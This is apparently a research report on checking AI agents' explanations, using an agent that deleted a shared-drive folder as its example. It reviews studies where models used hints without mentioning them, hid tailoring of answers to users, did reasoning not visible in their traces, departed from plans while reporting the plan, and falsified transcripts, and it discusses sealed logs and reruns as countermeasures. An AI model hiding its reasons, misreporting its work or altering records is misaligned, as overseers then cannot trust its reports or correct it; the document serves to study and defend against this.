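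In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on performance, although it made people slower. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing did change their performance, usually for the better. Ericsson was testing his own theory, and an average near zero could still come from opposite effects cancelling out, like the two Russo and colleagues found. But the distinction between saying what one is thinking and explaining why has held up well.

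### Choosing from the best reasons

Explaining can also make a decision worse. In 1991, Nisbett's co-author Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with them at all (0.11).

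Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people asked for reasons think of qualities that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their preferences to fit. The experts' ranking is only one standard of a good jam, and in tasks with a right answer, explaining more often helped. Whether their choices got better or worse, the students who gave reasons chose differently than they would have without being asked.

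A reason recorded before a decision may describe it correctly because giving the reason helped bring the decision about. The record is then accurate, but we can learn little from it about how the same person decides when nobody asks for reasons.

### Research plans fixed in advance

Scientists also give retrospective accounts of their work. A team that measures twenty things and finds an improvement in one can write its article as though that one had been the point of the study. The researchers may believe it, as Goethals and Reckman's students believed they had always opposed busing. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers put their plan in a public registry before they see the data. The plan names the primary outcome, which is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked.

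*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Trial investigators had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

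Because that split is perfect, anything else that changed around 2000 could also account for the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few alternatives. For example, about the same proportion of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments were not compared with active treatments more often. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

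Their best evidence for it comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered plan, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, and the reported success rate might have been close to the earlier 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome, so readers could not tell whether this had happened.

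Psychology has gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

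A little arithmetic shows how strange 96% is. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *w* the chance that a study detects a true effect, and suppose that a false hypothesis still produces a positive result 5% of the time. The share of positive results is then

*tw* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

Even if nine in ten hypotheses were true and studies detected 80% of true effects, only 72.5% of results would be positive. A rate of 96% would require almost every hypothesis to be true and almost every study to be large enough to confirm it. It is much more likely that negative results went unpublished or that researchers reworked their analyses until they got a positive result.

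Registration may not account for the whole 52-point gap, because researchers choose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for doubtful hypotheses or for replicating findings they distrust, since the journal will publish the result either way. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

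The evidence is mixed for ordinary preregistration, where the journal decides whether to publish after seeing the results. Schäfer and Schwarz found in 2019 that 64% of preregistered psychology publications had positive results, compared with 79% of others. But another team found that 193 preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results than 193 matched studies that were not preregistered. Filing a plan may change little unless something else makes people follow it.

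### Departures that nobody mentions

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared the plans with the published articles for 27 studies that appeared in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Only two studies followed their plan completely. In the other 25, the researchers disclosed every departure in one study and none in nine. The departures mostly concerned the number of participants, whom to exclude and how to analyse the data.

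The problem is at least as bad in medicine. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found discrepancies in all but nine. In total, the trial teams left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

A departure can be sensible. A team may find that its planned analysis doesn't suit the data, or fail to recruit enough people. Not mentioning the departure misleads readers, because those who see the badge will assume that the study matches the plan. In both cases the plans were public all along, which allowed outsiders to find the departures but didn't prevent them or make the authors admit to them.

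Recording a plan beforehand limits later choices only if the plan is specific. "We will exclude unusual responses" allows almost any later decision about what to exclude, so a plan needs a rule such as "we will exclude anyone who answers in under two seconds." In 2020 Marjan Bakker and colleagues compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written in a freer format. The detailed form left researchers less room to choose their methods after seeing the data, but both formats still left some.

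### The prediction for agents' notes

In this report, "advance records" include questionnaires, forecasts and research plans. If agents are like people, an agent that knows about the damage will misremember what it expected. This is easy to test on the agent with the shared drive. Before the deletion, the software records the agent's estimate of the probability that the folder contains anything irreplaceable, which is 10%. The experimenters then remove that estimate from the agent's context, tell some copies that the data is gone and others that all went well, and ask each copy for its original estimate. The copies told of the loss should recall a higher figure. If both groups recall the same figure on average, the prediction is wrong.

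As with Wu's false claims, an agent that can still reread the 10% figure should mostly avoid this error. But if compaction removes the figure, having written it should not protect the agent, and the person investigating will need a copy. That person also has to check that copy. For example, an agent's note that it would open the folder before deleting it only helps a researcher who compares the note with the agent's later apology.

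The human evidence also suggests asking the agent to note what it has checked, what it is about to do and what it expects to happen. Such a note can turn out to be wrong, unlike "I will clean up carefully", and it mostly concerns information the agent is already using. Asking for a justification is riskier because the agent may then delete whichever folder is easiest to defend deleting, as the students chose jams they could find reasons for. Developers can test whether a request changes the agent's behaviour by also running the agent without it, which is the silent comparison group that Russo and colleagues recommended.

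A note written in advance cannot include a cause the agent was unaware of. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would presumably have written "quality" on a form both before and after choosing the rightmost stockings. Similarly, if an out-of-date line in an instruction file made the agent more likely to choose the folder but didn't appear in its reasoning, the agent may give the name "tmp_old" as its reason both beforehand and afterwards. The two accounts would then agree even though both omitted the out-of-date line.

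## How far reasoning and plans written in advance match what the agent does

Many agents write out reasoning or a plan before they act, so the researcher with the missing folder may not have to rely on the agent's apology. The reasoning trace might include the inference that the name "tmp_old" suggests temporary files, and an earlier plan might include the step "open each folder before deleting it". But the trace may not show the agent's real reason, and the plan may not show what it really set out to do. Experimenters have tested traces by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the trace, and have tested plans by comparing them with what agents went on to do.

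### Planting a cause

To measure how often reasoning traces leave out a cause, such as an out-of-date line in an instruction file, experimenters plant one:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace from the second run mentions the hint.

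Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023 on models prompted to write out their reasoning. In one variant, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified it in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint while writing that they could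 see no hints in the question.

Young ran a larger test with 12 downloadable reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 runs, a model switched to the answer the hint pointed to. The models acknowledged about 70% of the hints that had changed their answers, excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

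DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, about twice its rate in the 2025 test. The increase is weak evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit and the provider may have updated the model. A second method of scoring the same runs gave a higher overall rate, 82.6%. These percentages depend heavily on how the hints are worded and what counts as a mention.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those quoting a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those describing the answer as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. If agents behave the same way, a false record of an agent's past choices could influence the agent and leave no sign in its reasoning.

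Chance may explain part of that last figure. Models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough. If a model switches to the hinted answer by accident, its trace can be complete without mentioning the hint. The hints about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers, compared with 3,232 for the stolen answer key, so accidental switches probably make up a larger share of the 650.

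Young also searched for keywords in the traces and in the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A keyword search is crude, but a gap this large is a good reason for developers to save the trace along with the agent's final message.

### Causes that arrive through a tool

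*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to examine option C first, and the model might then choose C because of what it found. A trace that reports only the examination would correctly give the model's immediate reason. Newell and Shanks made a similar objection to the stocking study, and the same reply applies here, that someone repairing an agent also needs to know about the hint.

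Most of what an agent reads comes from files, web pages and other tool results, not from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose. They put contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, to 15 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The context also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as Slack messages. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

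The team counted how often an answer matched the user's leanings and how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. If *f* is the share of answers that match and *v* is the share of those matching answers whose traces state the decision, the share that match without saying so is

*f*(1 − *v*).

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same text came in a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

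Some of this gap may not be concealment. Each question had two sides, and the evidence favoured each side equally often, so a model that ignored the evidence but took a side would match it about half the time. The overall match rate was between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Even so, some matching answers may have had nothing to do with the user's leanings, and this may have been more common when the evidence came through a tool. The result is still a reason for caution when investigating an agent, because an agent also reads old notes in files through a tool.

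### Good reasons for contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked 15 models pairs of questions that must have opposite answers. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

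When asked whether a particular river is south of a particular salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of them, it reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. The same reasoning implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

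The team tested 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model did much worse on one version than the other and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All these models are now old. The lowest rates could also come from ambiguous questions, which the team estimates make up about 2% of the set.

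The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, so in some of the flagged pairs the model may be reasoning honestly from different facts. In many pairs, models did cite different facts in the two versions, such as two release dates for the same film. But in 18% of a typical model's flagged pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts, which recall can't explain. The team could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal activity before it began to reason.

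When an agent argues for two contradictory answers, each argument looks sound on its own, like the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they hadn't chosen. An action log normally contains only one reasoning trace per decision, so it doesn't reveal the contradiction. A developer could test for one by asking one copy of the agent whether "tmp_old" is safe to delete and another whether it needs to be kept. If both say yes, neither copy's reasons deserve much trust.

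A trace can also describe work that the model never did. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model tried one example with *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" showed there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. Its final answer was right, but its reasoning contains no such examination. Similarly, an agent might write in its trace that it has reviewed a folder when the log contains no tool call that opened it.

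### When the steps have to be written down

Someone who multiplies two five-digit numbers on paper usually needs the intermediate figures to reach the answer, so the page is good evidence of how they got it. Similarly, a model's reasoning trace is more informative when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's answer was fixed before its reasoning ended, by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the rest of the reasoning after the answer was fixed. The paper notes that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, but if the answer does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning can be unfaithful in fewer ways.

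A stricter test is to change what the reasoning says and see whether the action depends on it, a property called causal faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this test to models that control vehicles. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the car should turn right. For the agent on the shared drive, an experimenter could replace "this looks temporary" with "this may be the only copy" and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

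Working out which of forty folders contain duplicates requires many intermediate results, so its reasoning trace is likely to be informative. Deciding to delete a folder because of its name takes one short step, which a model can make without writing anything. Many bad decisions by agents are probably short steps like this.

Some models can also do more reasoning than they write down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. This raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 10 percentage points on each of two tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on one task and 7 on the other, but its results may have been skewed because the researchers could not write the start of its replies.

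Some decisions may be largely settled before the trace begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who applied a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before the model had written anything. The classifier predicted, as accurately as a language model that had read the entire trace, whether the model would use a planted hint.

### From a stated reason to the next action

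An agent may state a decision rule in its trace and then not follow it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with poker, where simple arithmetic shows whether a decision follows from the reasons given. Before each move, the agent wrote down its chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, the rule it was using and its decision.

In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to break even on a call at 0.167. It wrote that it should raise if its chance of winning was more than 0.05 above the break-even chance. The difference was 0.253, but it decided only to call (match the current bet) because its hand was "marginal". Calling may have been reasonable, but it did not follow the rule.

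In one run, Haiku broke its own rule this way in 13.9% of decisions, nearly always by playing too cautiously. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the other model tested, made fewer of these errors.

By contrast, the agents almost always carried out the decision they had written. Across three models, their actions contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A cruder program, which guessed the decision from the agents' ordinary prose, reported mismatches in 22% to 26% of cases. It often mistook an option that the agent had mentioned and then rejected for the decision. Asking an agent to state its decision in a fixed format avoids this mistake.

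Even over such a short interval, an agent's actions sometimes contradict its reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a simulated maze in which a model wrote that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes flagging runs in which an agent names a risk in its trace but makes a forbidden tool call anyway.

### Keeping to a plan

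The poker agents wrote each decision immediately before acting on it, but a plan may have to guide an agent for dozens of steps while tool results pile up in the context. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep to their plans over time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. The four benchmarks covered simulated household chores (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

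Each agent wrote a plan, then worked one step at a time with the plan in its context. Afterwards, a program removed everything in the plan that wasn't an action and matched the remaining steps to the log. It counted the plan as followed only if every step appeared in the stated order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
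|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

A plan fails if the agent misses a single step, so longer plans would fail more often even if agents never lost track of them. Suppose an agent is equally likely to carry out each step, wherever it comes in the plan. If it fully follows 40% of its plans of a given length, it should fully follow 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of plans twice as long. The decline on Mind2Web roughly matches this calculation. The decline on ALFWorld is much steeper, which suggests that something else goes wrong in longer plans there, although there were few very long plans and they may belong to harder tasks.

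It is also hard to judge whether an agent has kept to its plan. In one run, an agent planned to carry a pillow to the sofa and then go back for a second. It first tried to take both from an armchair, but later fetched them one at a time. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71. The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, but they are still strong evidence that agents often depart from their plans.

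Agents depart from plans in ordinary use too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents on average never carried out 27.7% of what they had planned. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still have counted as following its plan. On the other hand, about a fifth of the planned steps that a language model extracted from the agents' text were not really stated plans.

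### What a departure means

Suppose the agent on the shared drive planned to open each folder before deleting it, but deleted "tmp_old" without opening it. The plan may have lost its influence as the context filled up, or it may never have influenced the agent's actions. The agent may also have had a good reason to change course, such as a message from the user saying that the folder was empty. "I forgot to check" would be accurate only if the plan had lost its influence, but the plan and the log would look much the same if it had never had any.

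Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, provide evidence for all three possibilities. They analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent using one of four models tried to fix software bugs. The developers supplied the plan, so the study tests whether agents follow instructions, not whether they do what they said they would do. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix.

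To test whether agents lose track of the plan, the researchers repeated it every five steps. With these reminders, DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, and all four models fixed more bugs. These results are consistent with a plan's influence fading as the context grows, but a reminder might also help an agent that never paid much attention to the plan.

Some departures from the plan looked sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When told to fix the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually reproduced it first anyway, which is the recommended order. In some cases, following the standard plan did harm because a model wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

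Even without the plan, Devstral-small worked mostly in the standard order, so its apparent adherence to the plan came largely from habits learned in training. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan less closely than the other models did, but it fixed far fewer bugs without it. How closely an agent matches a plan therefore doesn't show how much the plan influenced or helped it. To find out whether a plan mattered in a particular failure, an investigator needs to rerun the task several times without the plan or with a different one.

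An agent that departs from its plan is not necessarily doing bad work. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Developers change code for many reasons, so this is only a rough measure of quality. But a system that flagged every departure would apparently not have helped these developers find the code that needed changing.

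When an agent departs from its plan without saying so, its final report may describe the plan instead of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the plan and with the log. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured it, because if an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, and the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. But after large departures, reports tended to match the plan better than the log, which the measure doesn't guarantee. An investigator who checks a report only against the plan could therefore find that they agree when both are wrong about what happened.

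### Making the software follow the plan

Developers can also have software control the order of the agent's steps. Oota and colleagues built a version in which the agent chooses one of four types of plan and the surrounding software controls how the plan runs. The first type has a fixed list of steps. In the second, the agent revises the remaining steps after each result. In the third, a coordinating model divides the task into smaller goals and assigns them to workers. In the fourth, called search, the agent writes several complete plans and tries each one from a fresh start, and a judging model picks the best attempt.

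On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 44% of the time with no plan and 48% with a plan it could ignore. With search, its success rate rose to 92%. On software repairs, dividing the task into smaller goals raised its success rate from 36% to 44%.

Search benefits both from enforcing the plan and from allowing several attempts at each task, usually three or four. When Oota and colleagues gave the models three attempts without a plan and used the same judge, the models still scored 12 to 38 percentage points lower on the household tasks than they did with search. The other three types of enforced plan raised DeepSeek's success rate to 56%, 63% and 84%, so enforcement appears to help even without extra attempts, but how much depends on the kind of plan. The effect also varies by model, since Gemma did worse with search than with any of the other three types.

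Search is also unsuitable for many real tasks. The software can reset a simulated kitchen between attempts, but it can't delete a real folder three ways and choose the best outcome. For an agent with access to real data, a more useful kind of enforcement is a rule that blocks the delete command until the log shows the agent has opened the folder.

Agents forced to follow a fixed list in order finished it within the step limit in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks. Another model rated the plans before execution, but its ratings had almost no relationship with which tasks succeeded.

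If the software enforces the plan, an investigator knows that the plan controlled the order of actions. When step 4 is "delete tmp_old", for example, the plan explains why the deletion came at that point. It doesn't explain why the model included that step. The reason might be an old note that the model read through a tool and never mentioned in its reasoning.

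## Checking a later account against a record the agent cannot alter

Even when software makes an agent follow its plan, an investigator may not know why the plan included deleting the folder. The researcher can ask, but by then the agent knows that the data is gone. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) adds that an agent working on someone's files or email while they are away produces most of the record of its own work. A reader of that record may not be able to tell whether the agent changed some code to test an idea it already had or thought of the idea afterwards.

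Anchored explanations deal with part of this problem. These are explanations given after an action and checked against a reason, plan or expectation recorded before it, much as readers can check a research article against its preregistered plan.

### From the entry to the comparison

Suppose the agent on the shared drive is about to delete "tmp_old":

1. The agent states the action, its reason, the result it expects and what would make it stop.
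2. Software outside the agent adds the time, seals the entry so that any later change will show, and stores it where the agent can't write.
3. The software runs the command and logs what changed on the drive.
4. When the researcher asks why the folder is gone, the agent gives its later account.
5. The researcher, or a program, compares the account with the entry and the log.

| Part of the entry | What the agent might write | What the researcher can compare it with |
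|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete the folder "tmp_old" | The command in the log |
| Reason | The folder holds only test data | The later account, and what the agent had read by then |
| Expected result | 40 gigabytes freed, all other folders unchanged | The drive after the deletion |
| Reason to stop | A file in the folder that exists nowhere else | Any check in the log before the deletion |

The agent may later say it thought the folder held only test data. If it gave the same reason in the sealed entry, it didn't make that reason up after learning of the loss. If it wrote in the entry that the user had asked for the deletion, the researcher has grounds to doubt the later reason. The log may undermine both reasons, for example by showing that the agent never opened the folder and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

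The stopping condition helps the researcher interpret an apology such as "I should have looked inside", which can follow either of two failures that probably need different repairs. If the agent wrote that it would stop if it found a unique file, but never looked for one, it had a sensible rule and didn't apply it. If it named no such condition, it may never have considered the danger.

An agent that can reread its entry before answering may copy it. The researcher would then learn only what the agent wrote before the deletion, which they could have learned by reading the entry themselves.

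*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) offers a way to compare an account with the log. For each requirement of a task, it separately tracks whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met, whether the agent's own text supports this, and whether anything the environment returned supports it. Suppose the requirement is that a copy of the folder exists elsewhere. The agent treated this requirement as met when it deleted the folder, and its notes might include a line supporting that. But if no tool result ever showed a copy, the only support is the agent's own text.

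### Checks that don't wait for a question

Software can do some of the comparing before anyone asks for an explanation. *EPISTEME* (2026) does this for coding agents. With each command, the agent must also give the type of action and a reason, or the software rejects the call. The software compares the agent's workspace before and after the command, notes any conflict with what the agent declared, and records the declaration next to the observed effects in a journal. If an agent declared that a command would only read files but the command deleted one, the journal should show the conflict.

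*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's claims before an action runs. The software compares them with facts it obtained independently, such as a certificate of what the user wants, a trusted description of the tool and the current policy. An agent that falsely claimed the user had requested a deletion could fail this check. For risky actions, the software may also ask a person to confirm, even when the explanation is consistent with the facts.

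*Look Before You Leap* (2026) requires the intended effect to be fixed before the action runs, and the software refuses any action it can't carry out validly and unambiguously. This could stop a command that matched two folders when the agent meant one. It would not have saved the survey data, because the agent meant to delete "tmp_old" and its command did that.

None of these checks can confirm why an agent acted. Suppose an agent says it chose to delete a folder because "the folder holds only test data." Software could test whether that is true by looking inside, but no fact about the folder can confirm that this was the agent's reason for deleting it.

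### How a seal works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same code. The software can calculate the code when the agent submits its entry and store it where the agent cannot access it. Months later, an investigator can recalculate the code from the stored entry. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the text.

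The text can't be recovered from the code, so someone has to keep the entry as well. The code is also useless if the agent can replace both it and the entry. One improvement is to link the entries in a chain. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and H is the hash function, the code for that entry is

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each code depends on the one before it, so changing entry 12 changes its code and every later one. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could still recalculate all the codes, so a copy of the latest code should be kept elsewhere. The software can also sign entries with a secret key, which lets other people check the signatures but not forge them.

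*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) illustrates how this might work with a security team whose agents find a fault, recommend a repair, obtain a person's approval and carry out the repair. The software seals the record of each stage. If an auditor later doubts that the approval came before the repair, they can recalculate the codes and compare them with the sealed ones. Nobody has tested the system in such a case.

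METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* argues that sealing could have made it harder to rewrite records already captured, but sealing can't correct a record that was false when it was captured.

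### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a system of sealed entries in detail. It is an internet draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual's proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, and it expires on 30 December 2026.

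Before each action, the agent must submit an entry that names the action, its goal and the reasoning behind it. The agent also classifies that reasoning, for instance as following a rule, carrying out an instruction or drawing its own inference. It rates its confidence that the action is appropriate from 0 to 1 and marks whether a person should decide instead. The software that controls the agent's access checks the entry, signs it and adds it to the log before deciding whether to allow the action. It then logs its decision and the result.

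Sato concludes that nobody can fabricate an intention afterwards in a system that follows the draft. If the software works as specified, nobody should be able to change the entry unnoticed, but the agent can still give a wrong reason in advance. Sato acknowledges this in the previous version of the draft, dated 10 June 2026, and calls the entry a declaration, not proof. That version argues that the entry is still valuable because an agent that declares one thing and does another leaves evidence of the mismatch.

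The automatic check for such inconsistencies only compares the name of the action in the entry with the name of the action that ran. It ignores the goal and the reason. If the agent declares that it will delete "tmp_old" because the folder holds only test data, and then deletes it, the software records a match, even if the folder held survey data or something else had led the agent to delete it. A person or another program has to check the goal and the reason.

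The draft also uses later events to check the agent's confidence. The software logs a warning if, over a window of at least ten entries, more than 40% of the actions the agent rated at 0.8 or above were refused or referred to a person. This tests whether the agent can predict what the software will permit, not whether its actions turn out well. An agent that rated a permitted deletion at 0.95 would pass, even if the deletion destroyed the only copy of the data.

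The entry has no required field for an expected result or a stopping condition. *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a companion draft, partly fills this gap with a session-wide declaration of the expected outcome, the conditions for success and failure and, optionally, a fallback plan. The software hashes the declaration, locks it and, at the end of the session, records whether the final state matched it. A mismatch would show that the session didn't go as expected, but a single declaration for the whole session is little help in explaining step 12.

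How well the log resists tampering depends on where the software runs. The June 10 version describes three levels. At the lowest, the software can be a library inside the agent's own environment, where the agent may be able to reach the signing key. At the next level, it runs as a separate process and keeps the key from the agent. At the highest, special hardware protects the key.

### What an auditor needs to know

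*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes what a record must contain for an auditor to judge an agent's conduct from it. The auditor must be able to tell what the agent did and in what context, whether it followed the relevant rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

Even a very long log may not show whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose a rule requires agents to open a folder before deleting it, but the log doesn't record when agents open folders. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a separate verdict for such cases and point out that nobody can add the missing information afterwards.

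One paper grades a log's protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log accepts only new entries, so nobody can delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a chain of hashes and level 3 adds signatures, which let outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that made it. Only two of the earlier approaches surveyed in the paper had any protection that reveals tampering.

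The five requirements don't include the agent's reason for acting, so a system could meet all of them and still leave the researcher without a stated reason for the deletion. The framework describes a good action log, but an advance record would have to supplement it.

### What each source can answer

No single source answers all three parts of "Why did you do that?" well:

| Source | What happened? | What led the agent to do it? | What would have changed it? |
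|---|---|---|---|
| Later account alone | Partly, if the agent can still read the relevant steps | A suggestion, which may be only a plausible guess | Another suggestion |
| Advance record | Only what the agent meant to do | The reason the agent gave before it knew the outcome | Only what the agent expected would make it stop |
| Action log | Yes, if complete | What the agent had read, but not what influenced it | No |
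| Rerun with the alleged cause removed | No, because it creates a new run | Strong evidence, given enough runs | Yes, for the change tested |

Several systems use reruns to diagnose failures. *DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by editing the run at the suspected step, replaying it, and checking whether the agent now succeeds or gets further. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps and reruns what follows, looking for small changes that turn the failure into a success. It found them for a substantial share of failed runs in mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research.

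A change that fixes a failure doesn't necessarily test the agent's explanation of it. To test an agent's claim that it failed because of a folder's name, the researcher has to rename the folder and change nothing else.

One rerun proves little, so the researcher needs to run each version several times. If the agent deletes the folder in 16 of 20 runs with the old name and in 4 of 20 with a neutral one, the name almost certainly matters. If the counts are 16 and 15, the name may have had no influence, or the old note may have been enough to cause the deletion by itself. To find out which, the researcher needs four sets of runs: one with both the name and the note, one with only the name, one with only the note, and one with neither.

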